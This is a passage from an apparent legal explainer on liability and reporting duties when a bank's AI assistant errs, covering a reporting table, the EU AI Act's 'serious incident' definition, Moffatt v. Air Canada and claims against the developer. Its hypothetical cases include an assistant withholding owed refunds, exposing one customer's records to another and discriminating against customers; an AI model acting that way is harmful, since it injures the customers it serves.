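| The assistant withholds a refund that the bank does owe | Nobody, under the AI Act | The bank, to the customer |
| The assistant shows one customer's records to another | The bank, to the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The bank, to the customer whose records it showed |
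| From December 2027, the overdraft tool unlawfully discriminates against a group of customers | The bank, to the authority that supervises it | The bank, to those customers |

The mistaken £480 refund is not a "serious incident" under the Act. That term covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't require the bank to tell the developer about the refund either. Banking rules and the bank's contracts may still require reports, particularly if the same fault has caused hundreds of wrong payments.

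A customer who is owed a refund will seek it from the bank, and the bank can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong rules for claiming a bereavement fare. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger. The decision doesn't bind courts in Ireland or Britain, but a bank that had put its own name on the assistant would be in much the same position.

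Whether the bank could then recover money from the developer or the platform depends mostly on its contracts with them, which usually limit the supplier's liability for what a model produces. A claim over a single £480 refund would cost the bank more in legal fees than it could win. If the bank claimed for several thousand refunds, it would need the recorded inputs and the repeated runs on both versions of the model to show that the new version had contributed. The developer would ask to see the same records, and could use them to point to the bank's own instruction to process approved refunds promptly.
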